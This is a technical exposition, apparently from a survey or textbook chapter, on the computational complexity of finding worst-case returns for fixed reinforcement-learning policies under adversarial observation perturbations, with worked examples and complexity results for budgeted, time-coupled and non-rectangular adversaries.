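To see why this is exact, suppose the values for step $t+1$ are correct. Once the agent is in $s'$, $V_{t+1}(s')$ is the lowest expected total of later rewards the adversary can achieve, whatever it did at step $t$, because its earlier choice doesn't limit its later ones. Its best choice at step $t$ is therefore to cause the action with the lowest sum of immediate reward and expected later value. Recording this action for every state and step gives the worst-case adversary as well as the worst-case return.

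Dynamic programming computes $T$ values for each state. Each value requires comparing at most $|A|$ actions and, for each action, averaging over at most $|S|$ next states, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. The total work is therefore at most proportional to $T\,|S|^2\,|A|$. For 1,000 states, three actions and 80 steps, this is 240 million small operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

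If nothing is random, finding the lowest return is a shortest-path problem. The graph has one layer for each step, and each layer contains a copy of every state. Edges connect each state to its possible successors in the next layer, and the length of an edge is the reward for that transition. The lowest return is the length of the shortest path from the start to the last layer. Negative rewards cause no difficulty, because every edge leads forward and so the graph has no cycles.

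The worst action in a given state can depend on the time step. At the last step, the adversary should cause the action with the lowest immediate reward. Earlier, it may do better to let the agent collect a reward if that leads to a state where later rewards are lower.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes two decisions. In the start state, the adversary can make the agent take action A or action B, and neither earns an immediate reward. Action A leads to a safe state, where the agent earns 4 whatever the adversary does. Action B leads to a risky state, where the agent earns 10 if unperturbed, but an allowed perturbation makes it choose an action that earns 0. Without an adversary, the agent takes B and earns 10.

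| State | Actions the adversary can cause | Value without attack | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | one, earning 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risky | two, earning 10 and 0 | 10 | min(10, 0) = 0 |
| Start | A (to safe) and B (to risky) | 10 | min(4, 0) = 0 |

The calculation starts with the two later states. The adversary can limit the agent to 4 in the safe state and to 0 in the risky one, so B is the more damaging action and $R_{\mathrm{wc}} = 0$. The best attack perturbs only the second observation, because the agent already chooses B when the first is unperturbed.

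An adversary that compared A and B by their values without attack, 4 and 10, would cause A. The agent would then earn 4, which is less than its usual 10 but well above the worst case. If the worst action in the risky state earned 6 instead of 0, causing A would be right. To choose correctly at the first step, the adversary must therefore know how much damage it can do at the second.

### Policies that choose at random

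If the policy is random, an observation determines only the probability of each action. The adversary can then choose among the probabilities that allowed observations produce, but it can't pick the action itself. The minimum is therefore over false observations $\hat{s}$ in the allowed set $B(s)$:

$$V_t(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

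Suppose a good action has a worst-case value of 10 and a bad one has 0. The agent takes the bad action with probability 0.1 when it sees the true state, and 0.3 after the most damaging perturbation. The worst-case value is then $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. Using $\Gamma(s)$ would give 0, because both actions are possible. This is a valid lower bound, since an adversary that controls the action outright can do at least as much harm, but it is very loose.

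Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this recursion for runs with no fixed end, in which the weight on reward is multiplied at each step by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The values then no longer depend on the step number, and $V(s)$ appears on both sides of the equation. The equation can be solved by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ about 460 rounds reduce it to a hundredth of its initial size. Papers from 2026 still use this equation for the worst-case value of a fixed policy, including *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues) and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

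An example by Zhang and colleagues has three states and two actions, and the adversary may report any state in place of any other. The policy that is best without an adversary earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. But in every state, some false report makes the agent take an action that earns nothing, so the policy's worst-case value is 0 everywhere. An agent that chooses between the two actions with equal probability earns only 50 without an adversary, but it also earns 50 under attack, because its action probabilities are the same whatever state the adversary reports.

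### The adversary's own decision process

These recursions are value iteration, a method from the 1950s for computing an agent's best policy, except that the adversary minimises the agent's reward where the agent would maximise it. This is because, against a fixed policy, the adversary faces a Markov decision process of its own, in which the agent is part of the environment.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, set this process out. Its states are the true states, its actions are the false observations within distance $\varepsilon$, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If the adversary reports $\hat{s}$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

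$$\bar{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

An adversary that knows the policy and the environment can solve this process with any standard planning method, and one that doesn't can learn an attack through ordinary reinforcement learning.

The adversary may have almost as many actions in this process as there are states, because every nearby state is a possible false observation. But Russo and Proutiere show that when the policy is deterministic, the value of a false observation depends only on the action it causes the agent to take. The adversary therefore needs only one observation for each action in $\Gamma(s)$.

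Zhang and colleagues proved in general that the best policy in such a process is the worst adversary for the agent. In their construction, the adversary may report any state, but reports outside $B(s)$ carry a penalty so large that the best adversary never makes them. If the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty above 100 is enough, because the agent's discounted rewards cannot total more than 100.

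The standard theory of decision processes then implies that, with discounting and no fixed end, some worst adversary always gives the same false report in the same state. This adversary needs no memory or randomness, and it is the worst from every starting state. With a fixed horizon, the report may also depend on the step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) also proves that a worst adversary always exists for a fixed policy. The argument works for any quantity that adds up over the run. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) applies it to an adversary that tries to maximise the total penalty for safety violations, and proves that no random adversary does better than the best deterministic one.

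In a small maze experiment from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an adversary does great harm even though every single-step question is trivial. The agent looks up its actions in a table instead of using a neural network, and the adversary can report any of the four cells next to the true one. Without an attack, the agent reaches its target and earns 1. Under the best attack, it repeatedly runs into a trap and loses 1 each time, so its undiscounted return falls without limit.

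### How the horizon affects the difficulty

Any decision process can be turned into an adversary's problem by choosing a suitable agent. If the agent takes action 1 when it sees signal 1, action 2 when it sees signal 2, and so on, an adversary that can send any signal chooses every action. Finding the worst signals is then the same as planning in the original process with the rewards negated, so known results about the difficulty of planning also apply to the adversary's problem.

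In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied the problem of deciding whether a given action is the best first move for a given horizon. They showed that it is in P, and among the hardest problems there, if the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the process. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the problem is EXPTIME-complete if the horizon can be any number written in binary, which means that solving it takes exponential time whether or not P equals NP.

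The two results are compatible because value iteration runs for $T$ rounds, while a horizon of a billion can be written in only 30 binary digits. The running time is therefore polynomial in the horizon but exponential in the number of its digits. This matters little for a run of 80 steps, or even 100,000, where one round per step is feasible.

In discounted runs with no fixed end, the number of rounds value iteration needs may also have no bound that depends only on the numbers of states and actions. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) shows this with a three-state example. One option leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and another gives a single reward slightly below the stream's total discounted value. Value iteration counts one more reward of the stream in each round, so it selects the single reward until the running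 total exceeds it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a gap of one part in a million, this takes about 1,375 rounds, and smaller gaps take more.

This hardly matters for an estimate of $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$, because picking the wrong one of two nearly equal options changes the value very little. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a rule and improving it, can find the exact answer. Ye proved in 2011 that, for a fixed discount factor, it takes a number of operations polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, whatever the rewards.

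### Tampering with more than the observation

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the adversary's process to four kinds of tampering. It divides each step into four stages, and at each stage the adversary may replace the newest piece of information.

| Stage | What the adversary knows | What it may replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the state | the true state |
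| 2 | the state and observation | the observation |
| 3 | the state, observation and action | the action |
| 4 | the state, observation, action and reward | the reward the agent receives |

The adversary's states are all the combinations in the middle column. If there are $|S|$ states, $|O|$ observations, $|A|$ actions and $|R|$ possible rewards, their number is

$$|S|\,\big(1 + |O| + |O||A| + |O||A||R|\big).$$

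With 100 states, 100 observations, five actions and three rewards, this comes to 210,100. McMahan and colleagues give the bound as $|S||O||A||R|$, here 150,000. That is too small because it counts only the largest of the four groups of combinations, but four times the product is always enough. The size is therefore polynomial, and so is the time needed to compute the best attack, provided that rewards take finitely many values or the adversary cannot alter them.

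Giving the adversary only one choice at a stage disables that kind of tampering. If only the observation stage remains, the process is equivalent to that of Zhang and colleagues. When the policy is deterministic and memoryless and the rewards are deterministic, an even simpler version uses the environment's states as the adversary's states.

McMahan and colleagues tried this on a 10-by-10 grid with patches of lava. The agent has 20 steps to travel between opposite corners. It earns 1 on arrival and 1 for each further step there, and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best return is 3. With five actions there are about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ action sequences, but the recursion needs only $100 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ values. Although the adversary could interfere only in two unguarded regions of the grid, false observations lowered the return from 3 to −100.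 Replacing the actions directly lowered it further, to −160, as expected, because false observations can cause only those actions that the policy takes for some observation the adversary may report.

### What the recursion needs

For a deterministic policy, the recursion takes $\Gamma(s)$ as given. If the policy is a neural network, computing $\Gamma(s)$ means solving the NP-hard single-step problem for every state and every action other than the agent's usual one. A 100-state grid with five actions would require 400 such checks, or 24 hours at 3.6 minutes each. The number of checks doesn't depend on the horizon, because the answers for a state can be reused at every step. If the list of states is short, the horizon adds only polynomial work, and all the NP-hardness comes from the network. Approximate sets still give bounds on $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$. Extra actions can only lower the computed values,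 so a set that includes impossible actions gives a certified lower bound, and one that omits possible actions gives an upper bound.

The adversary must also see the true state. If it must choose its perturbations in advance in a random environment, as in the roadworks example, the recursion gives only a lower bound on the return it can force.

Dynamic programming over states requires a separate limit on the perturbation at each step. An adversary is called *rectangular* if its choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. If the perturbations instead shared a total budget, $V_{t+1}(s')$ would no longer be a single number, because future damage would depend on how much of the budget was left.

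The agent's policy must be fixed and depend only on the current observation. McMahan and colleagues handle a policy with finite memory by making the memory part of the adversary's state. But if an agent remembers its last four observations and there are 100 possible observations, it has $100^4$, or 100 million, possible memories.

If the agent can choose its policy in response to the adversary, the problem becomes a game. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that in some environments no policy is best from every starting state, even if the agent remembers everything it has seen. They therefore look for an approximately optimal pair of strategies for a given distribution of starting states, and they test their algorithm on Freeway, where it looks 12 steps ahead. McMahan and colleagues show that computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general.

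Above all, dynamic programming requires that the states be few enough to list. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment. An environment with 100 on-off variables can have $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$, and a table with one value for each is as impractical as a list of trajectories.

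## What changes when the states cannot be listed

Such a table cannot be built for an agent that plays Atari games from the screen. An 84-by-84 image with 256 grey levels can take $256^{7056}$ forms, a number with 16,993 digits. Most of these images are noise that no game shows, and the true state is the content of the console's memory. But even the 128 bytes of memory in an Atari 2600 allow $2^{1024}$ states, or about $10^{308}$. A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so its states cannot be listed at all.

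The adversary instead has a short description: the weights of the policy network, and a program or a set of equations for the environment. Sometimes a short description replaces a table that did exist, as with the aircraft networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the original lookup tables took up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, while the 45 networks that approximate them need about 3 MB.

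When the states cannot be listed, complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the problem's description. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013), in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, describe a state by $n$ on-off variables and an action by a circuit of logic gates. The circuit takes the states before and after a step and outputs the probability of that transition. It can be small, whereas a list of the states is always exponentially long in $n$, as Liberatore (2004) points out. By this measure, dynamic programming takes exponential time, but other methods may do better.

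### A run as one large network

Take an environment that is deterministic and piecewise linear, which means that flat boundaries divide its states into regions and its transition rule is linear within each. A car that rolls at constant speed and stops dead at a wall is an example. If $f$ is the transition rule, each step computes

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ \pi(s_t + \delta_t)\big).$$

Feeding the result of each step into the next gives a single computation that contains $T$ copies of the policy network. Its inputs are all the perturbations $\delta_0, \dots, \delta_{T-1}$ and its output is the return. For 80 frames of an Atari game, it has 564,480 inputs. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) unrolls neural controllers in this way, with the start state and one disturbance per step as inputs. Those disturbances act on the system rather than the observation, but the steps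 are chained in the same way.

The search for the worst run is now a single-step question about a bigger network, and a "yes" answer still has a short proof. As in the single-step case, the proof lists which ReLUs are active, but it now does so for every step and also records which action scores highest and which region of the environment the state is in. A linear program can then check the list. The list's length is proportional to $T$, so the problem is in NP if we write the horizon in unary, which makes the input at least as long as the run. The problem is already NP-hard at $T = 1$, by the reduction from 3-SAT, so it is NP-complete for one step or a thousand, despite the exponential number of trajectories.

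A longer horizon can still make the search much slower in practice. With 10 unstable ReLUs per step, there are at most 1,024 patterns of active and inactive neurons over one step and at most $2^{800}$, or about $10^{241}$, over 80 steps.

The horizon alone can also cause NP-hardness, even with a policy so simple that $\Gamma(s)$ is obvious. Suppose the adversary can cause action 0 or action 1 at every step, and the environment stores the first $n$ actions as the values of the $n$ variables in a 3-SAT formula. At step $n+1$ the agent earns 0 if these values satisfy the formula and 1 if they do not, so $R_{\mathrm{wc}} = 0$ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. No single step is difficult, and the environment's description is about as long as the formula. But unlike in the simplified Freeway game, no two action sequences lead to the same state, so after $n$ steps there are $2^n$ possible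 states, each with its own value.

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies an opponent that chooses the next state from a finite set at every step. It proves that deciding whether a ReLU agent stays safe for a given number of steps, whatever the opponent does, is coNP-complete, and that the problem is already hard for one step. Here the question is whether no damaging sequence exists, the opposite of the question above.

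They also tried exact verification on a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The system has nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the pilot may respond to each advisory with one of three accelerations. Their tool translates the networks into mixed-integer linear programs, in which a variable restricted to 0 or 1 records whether each ReLU is active. One version solved a separate program for every sequence of accelerations, running eight processes in parallel. It took 0.6 seconds to prove one second of flight safe and 797 seconds to prove six seconds safe, which involved 729 sequences. A version that put all the sequences into one large program had not finished after two hours for four seconds of flight. Finding a danger was much quicker, because a single unsafe sequence is enough to disprove safety. For an aircraft descending slightly faster, the parallel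 version found an unsafe run of three steps in under two seconds.

Newer tools can handle more time steps on small systems. The program by Akinwande and colleagues applies branch and bound to the whole unrolled graph, and it verified a cruise-control system over 50 steps in half a second. But neither it nor the five other tools they tested could settle a quadrotor over the same horizon, and the quadrotor has only 12 state variables, compared with 7,056 pixels in an image.

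### Very long and unlimited horizons

If we write $T$ in binary, a proof that covers every step can be exponentially longer than the input. Bournez and colleagues worked out what this does to reachability when a ReLU network with at most four neurons per layer runs repeatedly on its own output:

| Limit on the number of repetitions | Complexity of reachability |
|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete |
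| Written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | undecidable |

NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs. Approximating the lowest output to within less than 1/4 is just as hard as computing it exactly at each of the three levels.

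The adversary in this theorem chooses only the starting point, and the network then runs without further input, so the theorem does not directly cover perturbing every observation. The hardness still carries over to that case, though not at a width of 4. The adversary influences the agent's first action through $\delta_0$, and an environment can use that action to set the starting point, then run the network by itself and ignore every later action.

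The construction depends on magnifying tiny differences. Each simulated move along the computer's tape multiplies a number by 4, so after 80 moves a difference of $10^{-48}$ between two starting points can grow to more than 1. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks that never magnify differences would not fall in the two upper levels of the table, but they have not proved it.

With no limit on the horizon, a problem can be undecidable even when there is no adversary. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, show this with a network that simulates a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose memory is two whole numbers. Its programs may add 1 to a number, subtract 1, jump to another line if a number is zero, or stop. No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it will ever stop. The network takes the current line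 number and the two counters as inputs and outputs their values after the next instruction. For each line of the program, a small group of neurons outputs 1 if the machine is on that line and 0 otherwise, which switches on the right instruction.

This network has six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and its width grows with the length of the program. The environment simply uses the network's output as the new state, and there is only one starting state. One hidden layer is also enough if the network has more inputs and outputs and takes seven rounds per instruction. The counters in this network can grow without limit, whereas the four-neuron networks store their memory in the digits of numbers between 0 and 1.

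A fixed horizon removes the undecidability, because one can run the machine for $T$ steps and check the result. Discounting has nearly the same effect, because rewards far enough in the future add little to the total, so a finite horizon is enough for an approximate answer.

### Random environments with short descriptions

If the environment is random, a list of actions no longer proves that the return can be brought down to a given level, because the worst adversary reacts to chance and its plan may need exponentially many branches. Papadimitriou's *Games against Nature* (1985) treats such problems as a game on a logical formula, in which a player and a series of coin flips take turns setting the variables. Deciding whether the player can make the formula true with probability above one half is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory,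 however long that takes. An algorithm can search the adversary's choices and the outcomes of chance one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch and a few running totals, so it needs little memory even when there are exponentially many branches.

Goldsmith and colleagues credit Littman (1997) with showing that planning in environments with short descriptions is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is polynomial in the length of the description, and EXPTIME-complete in general. As with listed states, these planning results also apply to adversaries. An EXPTIME-complete problem certainly has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas a PSPACE-complete problem has none only if PSPACE is larger than P, which nearly everyone expects but nobody has proved. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, call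 PSPACE-complete problems "probably" intractable and EXPTIME-complete problems "provably" intractable.

The difficulty of the search also depends on whether the adversary reacts as the trajectory unfolds or fixes its list of perturbations in advance. The table assumes a polynomial horizon and sets $\Gamma(s)$ that are easy to compute.

| Environment | Adversary that reacts | Adversary with a prepared list |
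|---|---|---|
| Random, states listed | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Deterministic, short description | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Random, short description | PSPACE-complete | $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete |

In the first row, the weaker adversary has the harder problem. It must choose its list of perturbations in advance, and the same list applies however the random events turn out. The best perturbation at one step therefore depends on all the states the agent might be in by then, so one value per state is no longer enough to find it.

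$\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, in the last row, is the class of problems where checking a proposed solution requires solving a counting problem. Even deciding exactly whether a given list of actions succeeds with some required probability is as hard as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula. In practice, sampling gives an estimate without this exact calculation. In Pong, for example, the average score over 10,000 runs has a standard error of at most 0.21 points.

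### When the adversary can only run the simulator

All of these results assume that the adversary can read the description. A tester often has only a black-box simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a next state and a reward. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) proves a lower bound for this case that holds whether or not P equals NP. In the proof, the only reward is at a random leaf of a binary tree of depth $H$, and any planner must make on the order of $2^H$ calls to the simulator to find it.

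The equivalent for an adversary is an environment in which the agent earns 1 at the end of every run except one. With $b$ possible actions at each step, there are $b^T$ sequences, and trying one reveals only whether that one is bad. After $q$ different trials, the probability of having found the bad sequence is $q/b^T$, so a 50% chance of finding it takes $b^T/2$ trials. With two actions and 80 steps, that is $6 \times 10^{23}$ trials, or 19 billion years at a million per second. A tester who stops earlier without finding it still does not know whether $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is 0 or 1.

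A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would not change this, because it would need a description of the environment as input. Given the source code, the same search might be trivial, since the code could contain the bad sequence explicitly. The hidden leaf is also an extreme case, because in most games the score changes along the way and shows which sequences are promising, and different sequences often lead to the same state.

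Kearns and colleagues also found a planning method, called sparse sampling, whose running time does not depend on the number of states. An adversary using it runs the simulator $C$ times for each of the $k$ actions it can cause in the current state, then does the same from every sampled next state, and so on to depth $H$. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples for each action and picking the action with the lowest average. The sample size $C$ can be the same for a thousand states or infinitely many because the method only has to estimate averages, just as an opinion poll does not need more respondents in a larger country.

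The tree, however, has $(kC)^H$ leaves. For rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a permitted error $\alpha$, Kearns and colleagues set $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $\lambda = \alpha(1-\gamma)^2/4$, and prove that it is enough to take

$$H = \log_\gamma \frac{\lambda}{V_{\max}}, \qquad C = \frac{V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(2H \log\frac{kHV_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2} + \log\frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda}\right),$$

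with $H$ rounded up. For two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 1 on a largest possible return of 10, this gives a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action, for a tree of roughly $10^{872}$ leaves. Sampling less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less, reduces the cost to about its square root, which is still $10^{436}$.

A tree that met these requirements would bound the discounted worst-case return from above and below. The attack's expected return would be an upper bound, and subtracting $\alpha$ from it would give a lower bound. A tree with three samples per action and a depth of five has only 7,776 leaves, but the theorem does not cover it, so it provides only an attack.

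The tree grows exponentially because every branch draws its own samples. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) instead draws one set of states for each step and shares it among all the branches. For each action in the previous layer, it gives more weight to the states that action is likely to lead to. With 1,000 states per layer, two actions and 50 steps, this requires computing about $10^8$ weights.

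They prove that the number of samples needed can grow polynomially with the horizon under several conditions. One condition is that the shared states overlap enough with the states each action leads to. The hidden-leaf tree fails this condition because no two sequences reach the same state, so a sample from one branch is useless for any other. Overlap is more likely in a physical system with noisy motion, since similar actions can lead to the same states.

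## Constraints that tie the steps together

Even with a short list of states, dynamic programming may miss the worst case, because the backward recursion assumes that the adversary's choice at one step does not restrict its choices at other steps. This is true when the only limit is a separate $\varepsilon$ for each step. But an attacker who wants to go unnoticed may have to ration its perturbations over the whole run, and one who tampers with a sensor beforehand must use the same error in every state. Such constraints leave the adversary fewer options, so they cannot lower the worst-case return, but they can make it NP-hard to compute.

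### Total budgets

Suppose the adversary may perturb at most $k$ steps of the run. Each state then needs $k+1$ values, one for each possible number of attacks left. Let $V_t(s,j)$ be the lowest expected reward from step $t$ onwards with $j$ attacks left, and let $a_0$ be the action the agent takes in $s$ when unperturbed. If

$$Q_t(s,a,j) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s',j),$$

the recursion becomes

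$$V_t(s,j) = \min\Big\{ Q_t(s,a_0,j),\ \min_{a \in \Gamma(s)} Q_t(s,a,j-1) \Big\},$$

and only the first term remains when $j = 0$. In the simplified Freeway game, eight attacks turn 6,400 combinations of step and height into 57,600. There are about $7 \times 10^{12}$ ways to pick eight of the 80 steps and one of two wrong actions at each.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the same device for an adversary that alters the environment's transition probabilities. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the probabilities may depart from their normal values at most $k$ times in a run. The solution uses $k+1$ copies of the states. Each departure moves the process to the next copy, and in the last copy the adversary can no longer change the probabilities.

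A budget on the total size of the perturbations is harder to handle because the amount left can take many values. For example, suppose a run has three steps and a budget of 7. At each step, the agent earns a reward unless a large enough perturbation makes it choose an action that earns nothing. Either way, it moves on to the next step.

| Step | Perturbation needed | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 11 |
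| Second | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 3 | 5 |

Without an attack the agent earns 23. An attacker who starts with the most damaging step, or with the most damage per unit of budget, spends 5 on the first step and can afford nothing else, which leaves the agent with 12. Attacking the second and third steps uses the whole budget and leaves it with 11, the worst case. The recursion finds this by keeping a separate value for each amount of budget left:

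| Budget left | Lowest reward from the third step on | Lowest reward from the second step on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 to 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

Attacking at the first step would leave the adversary with a budget of 2 and let the agent earn 12 later. Holding back gives the agent 11 now but nothing afterwards, so the adversary should hold back.

This is the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each item becomes a step, its weight becomes the perturbation needed at that step, and its value becomes the reward lost. Every knapsack problem can be translated this way, and knapsack is NP-hard, so computing the worst-case return under such a budget is NP-hard too. This is true even though the environment has one state per step and finding $\Gamma(s)$ means comparing two numbers.

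An instance is hard only if its perturbation sizes have many digits. If all sizes are whole numbers, the table has one row for each amount up to the budget $B$, and the work is proportional to $B$. Images with 256 grey levels are therefore manageable when size means the largest change to any pixel. Each perturbation then has size at most 255, so the total over 80 steps can take at most 20,401 values. A total $\ell_2$ budget, which certificates based on random noise use, limits the sum of squared sizes instead, and that sum can take far more values.

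When perturbation sizes are arbitrary, rounding them keeps the table small. With 80 steps, one can measure the budget in units of $B/8000$ and round every size down to a whole number of units. Attacks then count slightly less against the budget, so this is a relaxation and its value is a lower bound on $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$. The undercount is less than one unit per step, or 1% of the budget over the run, so the computed value lies between the worst-case returns for budgets of $B$ and $1.01B$. Rounding up instead yields an attack that stays within the budget, and hence an upper bound.

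Those two returns may still be far apart, because a tiny change in the budget can allow an extra attack. In the three-step example, lowering the budget from 7 to 6.99 raises the worst-case return from 11 to 12. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) adds the budget used so far to the state in this way for agents that must never exceed a budget. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) keeps the budget exact and rounds the rewards instead. For the adversary, this means computing the budget needed to push the return down to each of a limited number of levels.

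The problem is also easy if the budget has to hold only on average over many runs and the adversary may randomise, because the worst case can then be found by solving a linear program. In the example, the adversary would always attack the first step and attack the second step in half of the runs. This uses $5 + 2 = 7$ of the budget on average and gives an average return of 8.5. Since every adversary that stays within the budget on each run also stays within it on average, 8.5 is a lower bound on the true worst case of 11.

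Besides the set $\Gamma(s)$, all of these methods need the smallest perturbation that causes each action. Weng and colleagues proved that, for a neural network, this minimum is hard even to approximate in the $\ell_1$ norm.

### Perturbations that change slowly

A positioning error that jumps from three metres left to three metres right within a second would look suspicious. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, study adversaries that must also keep the change from one perturbation to the next small:

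$$\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\| \le \eta.$$

Here the adversary's options depend on its last perturbation, so the recursion works again once the state includes $\delta_{t-1}$. An error between −3 and 3 metres in half-metre steps has 13 possible values, so 1,000 states become 13,000. If the error has a north–south and an east–west component, there are 169 values and 169,000 states.

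When the perturbation can change only by a limited amount between steps, two perturbations that cause the same action are not interchangeable, because they allow different perturbations at the next step. The table therefore needs an entry for every perturbation, not just for every action. Such a table cannot be built for images, which have too many possible perturbations to list. Dropping the limit is a relaxation, so the ordinary recursion still gives a lower bound, but that bound may be based on jumps that the adversary cannot make.

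### One choice for several states

Remembering the past doesn't help an attacker who must make a single choice that applies to many states. Suppose an attacker can tamper with $n$ pixels of a camera before the run, setting each permanently to dark (0) or bright (1). The environment starts in one of $m$ states at random, and each state corresponds to one clause of a 3-SAT formula. The agent can always tell which state it is in. It takes a bad action, which earns 0 instead of 1, if the tampered pixels make that state's clause true.

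In any one state, seven of the eight settings of the three relevant pixels fool the agent. Fooling it in every state requires an assignment that satisfies the whole formula, so deciding whether the worst-case return is 0 is NP-hard, even with one step, $m$ listed states and a trivial policy. Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. The worst-case return is 0 for the first kind and close to 1/8 or more for the second, so even estimating it to within 0.06 is NP-hard.

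If the attacker could choose the pixels separately in each state, it would be rectangular and the problem would be easy. The exact definition comes from the theory of robust decision processes, in which the adversary picks the environment's transition probabilities from a set $\mathcal{P}$. The set is rectangular if it is a product

$$\mathcal{P} = \mathcal{P}_{s_1} \times \mathcal{P}_{s_2} \times \cdots$$

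with one factor per state, so that any allowed choice in one state can go with any allowed choice in another. False observations fit this framework when the policy is fixed, since an adversary that makes the agent act differently in a state changes the probabilities of what follows.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard when linear constraints tie the probabilities in different states together. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all its numbers are small, so rounding them does not help as it does for knapsack. Their proof starts from integer programming, the problem of satisfying linear constraints with whole numbers, and turns each constraint into one that bounds $\mathcal{P}$.

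Probabilities can be fractions, so such a proof needs a way to favour 0 and 1, which multiplying probabilities provides. If the agent earns a reward only after two transitions with probabilities $x$ and $1-x$, it earns the reward with probability $x(1-x)$, which is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. An adversary minimising the reward therefore avoids fractions, as it did in the one-step construction because of the term $|x_j - \tfrac12|$.

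Grand-Clément presents another proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, in which the states are $n$ towns and the adversary decides how the agent travels along one-way roads. The agent starts in its home town and earns 1 whenever it is there and nothing elsewhere. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, as always. The probabilities on the roads into each town must also add up to 1, which ties the states together.

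It forces the agent to return home after at most $n$ steps on average. With a discount factor $\gamma$, irregular return times only increase the total reward, so the return is never below

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

The adversary reaches this value only if the agent returns home after exactly $n$ steps every time, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. Such a trip is called a Hamiltonian cycle, and deciding whether a road map has one is NP-complete.

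### The rectangular hull and how loose it can be

The simplest way to get a bound is to ignore the ties between states. The rectangular hull of $\mathcal{P}$ is the smallest rectangular set that contains it, and it lets the adversary combine any choices that are allowed separately. Dynamic programming can solve this relaxation as long as the choice within each state is easy. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that the bound is one-sided, which for returns makes it a lower bound.

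Suppose the example with the towns has four of them, every town has a road to every other, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The true worst case is $1/(1 - 0.9^4) \approx 2.91$. In the hull, the adversary can send the agent from home to a second town and then back and forth between that town and a third forever, so the agent earns only its initial reward of 1.

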